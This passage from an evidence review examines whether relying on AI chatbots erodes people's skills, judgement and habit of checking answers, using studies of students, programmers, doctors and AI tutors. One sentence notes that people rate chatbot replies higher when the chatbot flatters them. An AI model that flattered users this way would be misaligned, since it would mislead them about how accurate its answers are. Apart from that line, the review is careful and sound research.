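Most adults in these experiments had learned fractions long before. A student who uses a chatbot may miss the practice needed to learn the material in the first place. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested this with 120 business students at a Brazilian university, who had two weeks to research a topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute talk. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and half to work without AI. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise 20-question multiple-choice test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right,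 and the others got 68.5% (d = 0.68).

This result can't be due to a brief slump after losing the chatbot, because the test came weeks later. However, the students with ChatGPT reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and people who study less usually learn less. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores fell from 1.10 to 0.65 points out of 10.

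Even the adjusted figure is uncertain, because it compares the groups at about 4.5 hours of study, which was unusually long for students with ChatGPT and unusually short for those without. It therefore depends heavily on the students who studied longest in the ChatGPT group and least in the other.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But the students took no test at the end of the two weeks, and the paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

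The harm may depend on the task. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports that using an LLM did not impede learning in a randomised experiment where people wrote essays, but did in another where they produced references, with a large effect (d = −1.3). The suggested explanation is that strict rules made the references more of a burden, so people handed the work to the LLM.

*PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and this caused a lasting drop in their scores on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This fits the idea of lost practice well, but like Barcaui's trial, it concerns students who failed to learn something, not people like Dana who might lose a skill they already have.

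### Essays and brain recordings

The best-known study of how chatbots affect thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third without tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) and measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was strongest in the people without tools and weakest in those using ChatGPT.

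After one of the sessions, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just produced, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups, according to a passage reproduced in Neon Vagabond's *Seriously?*, a blog post critical of the study. Many of the ChatGPT users had asked it to write the essay, so their failure to quote from it doesn't necessarily show that they had lost any ability to remember.

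A fourth session is more relevant to lasting effects. Eighteen participants came back and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their connectivity rose but stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

The debt may only reflect a lack of practice at the task. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study, whereas the people they were compared with had done so three times. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green adds that they were returning to a topic they had already written about, which may use different mental resources. People who moved from no tools to ChatGPT showed more brain connectivity, the opposite of what Green would have expected.

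In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that the paper gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Their best objection is that the search engine group quoted just as well as people without tools. If handing over more work always created more cognitive debt, the search engine group should have done at least somewhat worse.

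Kosmyna doesn't claim that ChatGPT damages the brain. She told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The study is decent evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but very weak evidence that they think worse afterwards.

### Whether people lose confidence

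Most of the evidence on confidence comes from surveys. In Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), as Barcaui summarises it, frequent users of generative AI reported less confidence in their critical thinking and less effort in solving problems. But they may have been less confident before they began using AI frequently, and surveys of students conflict on whether confident people are less dependent on it.

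Barcaui suggests that AI could instead make people too confident. A chatbot's fluent explanation may make a student feel she understands a topic when she has only followed the explanation's reasoning. Barcaui calls this "borrowed competence" and presents it as a hypothesis. If it is right, Dana might choose tenants worse after a year with the chatbot than she did before, but feel just as sure of her choices.

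Researchers could test both ideas by adding one question to experiments like those by Liu and colleagues. Just before the test, they could ask people how many of the three problems they expect to solve. If confidence falls, the AI group should expect to solve fewer than the control group. If people mistake the AI's ability for their own, the AI group should overestimate its score by more than the control group does.

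### Specialists who use AI every day

Experiments with students and paid volunteers can't show what happens to experts who have used AI at work for months. Colonoscopy provides some evidence on this, although the AI involved is a vision system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, not a language model.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The odds of finding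 an adenoma were 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The drop is worrying because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have changed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives this as a reason not to blame AI alone. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients, and that reason strongly affects how often doctors find something. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

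*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

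| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve slightly, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. This improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

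The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If the Polish doctors had got used to searching less, that habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose because the AI never helped them much.

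AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, though, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the result.

### From fifteen minutes to a lasting loss

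Probably no one forgot how to add fractions during a 15-minute experiment. The people who worked alone may simply have warmed up, since they had just done 11 or 12 problems themselves, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues can't distinguish lost practice from actual harm, because they had no group that did something unrelated. Suppose a third group had watched a film for 15 minutes before the same test. If that group had solved 71% of the problems, like the AI group in the second experiment, the assistant would have done no harm beyond replacing practice. If it had solved 77%, like the control group, that would mean the assistant had eroded an ability people already had.

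Liu and colleagues offer two explanations that would involve such harm. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than it used to. And if people never struggle through a problem by themselves, they don't find out what they are capable of. Either could make someone hand over the next task, but the experiments didn't directly test either explanation.

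Liu and colleagues also didn't test how long the effect lasts. The gap might close within an hour, come back at the same size after every session, or grow a little each time. A test given immediately after the assistant was removed can't distinguish between these. If the gap closes quickly, an outage will slow Dana down for a morning. If it grows with each session, a gap as small as 0.06 could become serious over a year of daily use. The Norwegian trial suggests that experts recover, or never lose much, whereas Barcaui's trial suggests that students who didn't learn something are still behind weeks later.

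The experiments also did not involve dependency, because people had the assistant for only a few minutes. Someone who feels uneasy without a chatbot might give up sooner than these participants did, or might work harder for fear of making a mistake.

### From fractions to judgement

A fraction problem has one right answer and a fixed method, whereas Dana, when she chooses a tenant, has to decide what to look for, weigh a late payment against a good reference, and defend her choice to the landlord. The reading experiment is somewhat closer to Dana's task, because people had to work out how one argument bears on another. But they chose from four options and didn't have to defend their answers.

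Persistence is more likely than arithmetic skill to carry over to judgement. Practising fractions doesn't make anyone better at choosing tenants, but a person who has got used to instant answers may be impatient with any slow task. The weak result on skipping in the second experiment is therefore more important than it looks. Dana could keep her judgement by making some decisions herself if AI mainly makes people lose practice at particular tasks, but if it makes them less willing to persist at anything, the effect could spread to decisions she has never used a chatbot for.

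The experiments might also understate the danger to judgement. People who got a fraction problem wrong saw the correct answer at once, but Dana may never learn that the applicant she rejected would have paid on time, so she has few chances to notice if her judgement gets worse. On the other hand, the experiments might overstate the danger, because people lost nothing by skipping a problem. Dana has an empty flat and a landlord waiting, which gives her a much stronger reason to keep going.

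### What a long trial would need

A convincing trial would last at least several months and begin with a test taken without AI help, so that researchers could see whether people got worse or just improved less than others. A company that already plans to give its staff a chatbot could host the trial by randomly choosing which teams get it now and which get it a year later. Usage records would show who used it and for what.

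The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To detect an effect of d = 0.20, as in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, researchers would need 392 people in each of two groups, or 784 in total. If 29% dropped out, as in Barcaui's trial, they would have to start with about 1,100. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would raise the number further, because colleagues tend to resemble one another.

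The tests should involve judgements whose outcomes the researchers already know. Letting agents, for example, could be given old applications from tenants who later did or didn't pay their rent. The agents would choose between applicants, explain their choice, and state how sure they were. Some files should contain a misleading detail, so the researchers can see who notices it. The agents' accuracy would show whether they had lost skill, and the time they spent before giving up would show whether they had become less persistent. Comparing their certainty with their accuracy would show whether they were underconfident or overconfident. The researchers should also measure dependency, to find out whether people who feel uneasy without the chatbot are the ones whose decisions get worse.

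Finally, the agents should take the test twice without the chatbot, once on the day they lose it and again after a month of working without it. If their scores have recovered by then, the decline was temporary. If they still score lower than colleagues who never had the chatbot, that would be good evidence that relying on it had weakened the agents' judgement.

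## The case that relying on a model is sensible delegation

Taking a chatbot away before a test shows how well people work alone, but this matters only if they will have to. Most accountants would do worse without a spreadsheet, and few people would conclude that spreadsheets have damaged their judgement. Defenders of reliance on large language models see chatbots the same way, and can accept that people lose some skills because people have always let skills go when something else could do the job better.

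### Knowledge outside the head

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs even when he isn't reading it. In their view, a process we would call thinking if it happened inside the head should still count as thinking when part of it happens outside.

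On this view, feeling less able without a chatbot isn't necessarily a sign that something is wrong. Otto would be lost without his notebook, just as Inga would be without her memory. We would learn little about how well he manages with the notebook by testing him without it.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person can look up as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and accepts what it contains without a second thought. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have consciously accepted the information earlier. The chatbot on Dana's phone is nearly always available, but it gives her conclusions she has never considered. Accepting them without a second thought is also riskier for her than for Otto, who wrote his notes himself. The more readily she accepts the chatbot's answers, as Otto accepts his notes,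 the more likely she is to follow its mistakes.

Relying on other people may be a better comparison. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for the way couples and teams divide what they need to know. Dana's husband might remember when the car needs servicing while she remembers which bills are due, and each only has to know to ask the other. In a 1991 experiment, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond gave a memory task to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. The couples remembered more than the strangers when nobody told them how to divide the task. When the researchers decided who should remember what, the strangers did better, perhaps because the instructions disrupted the couples' own system.

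When partners rely on each other to remember things, someone who loses a partner also loses what the partner knew. Yet hardly anyone would advise both partners to learn everything. But Dana has had years to find out which of her husband's memories to doubt, and she may not have that experience with the chatbot.

### When deferring pays

The argument from accuracy doesn't depend on where the mind ends. Suppose Dana has to predict whether each applicant will pay the rent on time. In this invented example, she is right 70% of the time alone and the model is right 90% of the time. If she always follows the model, she loses practice, and her accuracy without it falls to 60%. If the model is available for a share *a* of her decisions, her overall accuracy is:

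0.9a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.3a

This is higher than 0.7 whenever *a* is more than a third. If the model were available for 95% of her decisions, she would be right 88.5% of the time instead of 70%, even though she would do worse during outages.

More generally, deferring makes her more accurate overall when availability is higher than (p − d) / (m − d), where p is her original accuracy, d is her unaided accuracy after a period of deferring, and m is the model's accuracy. The table shows how the result changes if p stays at 70%.

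| Model's accuracy | Dana's unaided accuracy after deferring | Availability above which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 60% | Never |

Even if Dana's own judgement became no better than a coin toss, she would gain by following a 90% accurate model, as long as it was available more than half the time. So evidence that people lose skill does not by itself show that they should rely on models less.

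On these figures, Dana shouldn't overrule the model even when she disagrees with it. Suppose that each prediction is a yes or a no and that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. In 100 decisions, the model would be right and Dana wrong in 27 (0.9 × 0.3), and Dana would be right and the model wrong in seven (0.1 × 0.7). The model would therefore be right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or about 79%. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes a similar argument about authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that someone who keeps replacing a more reliable judgement with her own loses the benefit of access to it.

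### Errors, values and skills worth having

The calculation compares always deferring with never using the model, but Dana could do better by making her own prediction, then consulting the model, and looking more closely whenever the two differ. They would differ in 34 of 100 decisions, including seven of the model's ten errors. If a call to the applicant's previous landlord always showed which prediction was right, she would be right 97% of the time.

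If Dana's own accuracy fell to 60%, she would disagree with the model in 42 cases and find six of its ten errors. Her final answers would be right 96% of the time, one percentage point less than before, and she would make eight more phone calls. If she stopped making her own predictions, she would find none of the errors and be right 90% of the time, seven points less than before.

These numbers are optimistic, because a phone call won't settle every case. Dana would also catch fewer errors if she read the model's answer first and let it influence her. And 34 calls per 100 decisions may be worth making for tenancies but not for routine letters. Still, the example suggests that the habit of forming an opinion matters more than being especially good at it.

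The calculation also works only if Dana knows how accurate the model is. Perceived usefulness is a poor guide to accuracy, since people rate a chatbot's replies more highly when it flatters them. There is no accuracy to measure for a question such as whether Dana should forgive her sister.

Finally, people value some skills for their own sake. An amateur pianist wants to play music herself, even though a recording would cost less than a piano. Dana may want to be able to apologise to her sister in her own words, even if a chatbot would word it better. A student's essay is different because its main purpose is practice. Having a chatbot write it is efficient, but the student misses that practice.

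### When researchers decide how people use the model

Defenders of reliance also claim that how people use a model matters more than how much they use it. The best way to test this is to give similar people different versions of a chatbot.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and others had no chatbot. All of them then took a test without AI.

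| Students had | Practice problems solved, compared with no chatbot | Test score, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Since the students with hints also had a chatbot, access alone can't explain the harm. This is good evidence that design matters, but it supports only half of the defence. Although the students with hints did far better on the practice problems, they did no better on the test than those who practised alone, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out.

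Students may not notice this themselves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI overestimated their learning, even if they were high achievers. That fits Barcaui's idea of "borrowed competence", and it means students can't rely on their own impressions to tell which way of using a chatbot works.

Restricting access to a chatbot doesn't always help, either. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after some independent reading, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access outperformed those who had to read first by 0.21 standard deviations, which suggests that the restriction held the latter group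 back.

### When people choose how to ask

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what software developers learn when a chatbot helps them with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

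The developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on the quiz and the others scored 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for the case for delegation, because people need to be able to find errors when a model writes the code.

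Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted 24 developers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
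| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 developers who asked for explanations in one of the last three ways averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. The four who had the assistant fix their code made between 5 and 15 requests each and learned the least, so people who ask a chatbot a lot of questions evidently aren't always trying to understand the work.

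However, the groups are very small and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more able ones may have asked better questions. If the 12 high scorers were the more able half of their group, we should compare them with the more able half of the developers without AI, who would have averaged a little over 80%, judging by the spread of the scores. In that case, even the developers who asked good questions learned less than they would have without the assistant. Anthropic doesn't claim in its summary that the way people asked questions caused the difference.

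Contractor and Reyes (2026) report a more favourable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In supervised sessions, 211 undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without an ordinary chatbot. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to the chatbot raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the chatbot to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. These participants also chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference between the two groups may have another cause. But access was randomly assigned, so the overall gain is evidence that a chatbot without guardrails can help people learn.

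### Trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities last longer but have had mixed results. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a positive result from Sierra Leone in Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The technical report, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, were supposed to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it.

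Students in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Students who used Gemini for more hours gained more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use is harmful in itself. But students who were already better at maths benefited more. Each standard deviation of earlier skill added 0.195 to the gain, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the pair work and discussions that came with it, which Google and Fab AI acknowledge by calling the combination an integrated approach.

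The result from the University of Maryland looks much worse. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes. Compared with other sections of the same course, sections with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 standard deviations lower.

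Few of the students used it, however. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of those with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of these had just one session. If the whole drop in grades came from that 15%, each of them would have lost on average:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That is the difference between a student near the top of the class and one below the middle, which is not believable as the effect of a tool that many students opened only once. Something else probably explains much of the gap. With so few instructors, a few strict markers in one group could have contributed to it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

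It is also weak evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer.

Two other trials help to explain the contrast. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated clients. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before getting the answer. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, students used the Khan Academy maths program with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers, but they seldom used the tutor.

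| Trial | How the AI fitted into the course | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Teachers built lessons around it | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors designed it for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| *One Click Away* | Available during daily practice sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Available on the course website | −0.37 |

The gains are largest where teachers made the AI part of their teaching. That plausibly explains the difference, but the trials vary in too many other ways, including the students' ages and the tests, to be sure. Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave instructors, but the Maryland instructors could also choose the materials and switch on the tutoring mode, and most left it off. The instructors in the 19-university trial had proposed their own ideas for using AI, so they may have been unusually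 keen.

Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams, which makes their result more convincing than one based on grades. They excluded ten sets of classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent students from using AI. They had not planned this exclusion in advance, but it was sensible. The trial was too small to show which of the designs worked.

### What people ask for when nobody is teaching them

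Critics of the defence reply that most chatbot users have no teacher to structure their use and will mostly ask for answers. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people with an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. FutureEd reports that Anthropic also found that many college students appear to use Claude to get answers. By contrast, only 5% of conversations in the Sierra Leone classrooms focused on getting direct answers.

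The requests in the Maryland trial are harder to interpret. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that about 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, but this category includes both students who wanted to understand the work and students who wanted to avoid doing it. Only 0.7% of requests asked for feedback on the student's own work, so students rarely used the assistant to test their own thinking.

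In Shen and Tamkin's study, 21 of the 25 developers whose recordings were available asked for at least one explanation, which is evidence against the critics. However, the developers knew that a quiz would follow. The people doing fractions had less reason to learn, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. People seem to ask for explanations when they expect to need the knowledge.

Rules alone may not change how people use AI. In an early pilot of the coding study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. A school that limits its AI tutor to hints faces the same problem if students have an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

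Dana has no quiz to prepare for at work. She delegates sensibly when she asks the chatbot to write a routine letter and looks up the notice period. When she chooses between two applicants, she would do better to reach her own view first, but nothing at work requires it. Her manager could ask her to write down her choice and her reasons before she opens the chatbot. The whole decision took her about ten minutes before she had a chatbot.

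## Whether users still check what the model tells them

If Dana wrote down each choice of tenant before opening the chatbot, her manager could see how often it changed her mind. Whether the tenants paid their rent would also give him some idea of whether she had been right to change it. Researchers study checking in much the same way. Critics and defenders of reliance agree that people keep their judgement only if they notice when the model is wrong, and researchers can test whether people notice by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

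### Measuring the effect of advice

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their own answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Dana expects a flat to stand empty for 40 days, the chatbot predicts 60, and she settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so she has moved three quarters of the way to the chatbot's answer. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored that answer, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

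The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the flat stands empty for 58 days, the chatbot's advice has cut her error from 18 days to 3. If it stands empty for 41 days, her error has grown from 1 day to 14. The weight is 0.75 in both cases because the formula doesn't include the true answer.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose two rates that take the true answer into account. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice. In the invented example below, Dana and a colleague both predict whether each of 100 applicants will pay on time, and each disagrees with the chatbot on 60 of them.

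| | Dana | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, chatbot right | 40 | 40 |
| Adopted the right advice | 30 | 38 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | **30/40 = 0.75** | **38/40 = 0.95** |
| Right at first, chatbot wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Kept the right answer | 8 | 16 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | **8/20 = 0.40** | **16/20 = 0.80** |

Dana and the colleague both followed the chatbot in 42 of the 60 disagreements, so a researcher who counted only how often they followed it would see no difference between them. But the colleague ended up right in 54 of the 60, and Dana in only 38.

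The rates leave out the 40 applicants on whom each person and the chatbot agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whose judgement the person relied on. They therefore also leave out shared mistakes, such as when Dana and the chatbot both overlook a forged reference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes an older approach that counts such cases as over-reliance, although Dana would have made the same mistake alone.

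A high rate of rejecting wrong advice can also be misread without the rate of accepting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple text classifier, not a language model, advised them, and it was wrong about half of the reviews they saw. People who received only its verdict kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they changed 28.1% of their right answers after wrong advice and 29.6% of their wrong answers after right advice, so they were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Only about 55% of their first answers were right, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad.

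Researchers can also observe checking directly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people click on a chatbot's sources and ask follow-up questions. Someone who never does either may still score well on a short test because the model happened to be right.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. To test for surrender, they used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

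In the first experiment, 359 people each did seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that they could choose to use. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in this experiment and in the third, which tested the effect of rewards and feedback.

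| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who had access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

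The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer might have given it anyway. The chatbot's effect can be estimated from the fall in accuracy, which was 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. People consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only them, and they were as able as everyone else, the share of consultations in which it turned a right answer into a wrong one was:

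14.3 / 52.8 ≈ 27%

So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, the chatbot misled about 27, and the other 53 would probably have been wrong without it. This is still a serious effect, because more than half of the people who would have solved the puzzle alone followed the chatbot's wrong answer.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. But they also did much better without the chatbot. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with having no chatbot, and lowered the others' accuracy by about 12. These estimates are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they suggest that rewards and feedback made people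 more careful in general without specifically protecting them against bad advice.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a right answer from the chatbot was especially useful under a 30-second time limit. The limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice still got 71.3% of questions right under the limit when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

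### What happens without feedback

Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model and answered those five again. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

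When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people were no better at resisting the wrong one. They tended to rely on the model from the start and became more cautious only after seeing evidence of its errors.

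The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about the same as guessing, so participants often knew little that could help them judge the model's arguments. But people often ask for advice because they don't know the answer. Dana also gets little feedback on her choice of tenants.

People who can't check an answer can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether they do in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. The AI's answers were nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%.

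The second experiment also measured confidence, and half of the participants stood to win 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no money at stake | 28% | 10% |
| Right answers, money at stake | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence, no money at stake | 30 | 76 |
| Confidence, money at stake | 38 | 74 |

Putting money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less and answer more accurately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In a later experiment, the AI's advice appeared on screen unprompted. With no money at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

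These results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday life, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions and a model that would produce errors. Newer models often got all but the hardest question right. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer are less likely to look it up.

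### What workers say about checking

At work, people know more about the subject and have more to lose. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, for example by comparing an answer with official guidelines.

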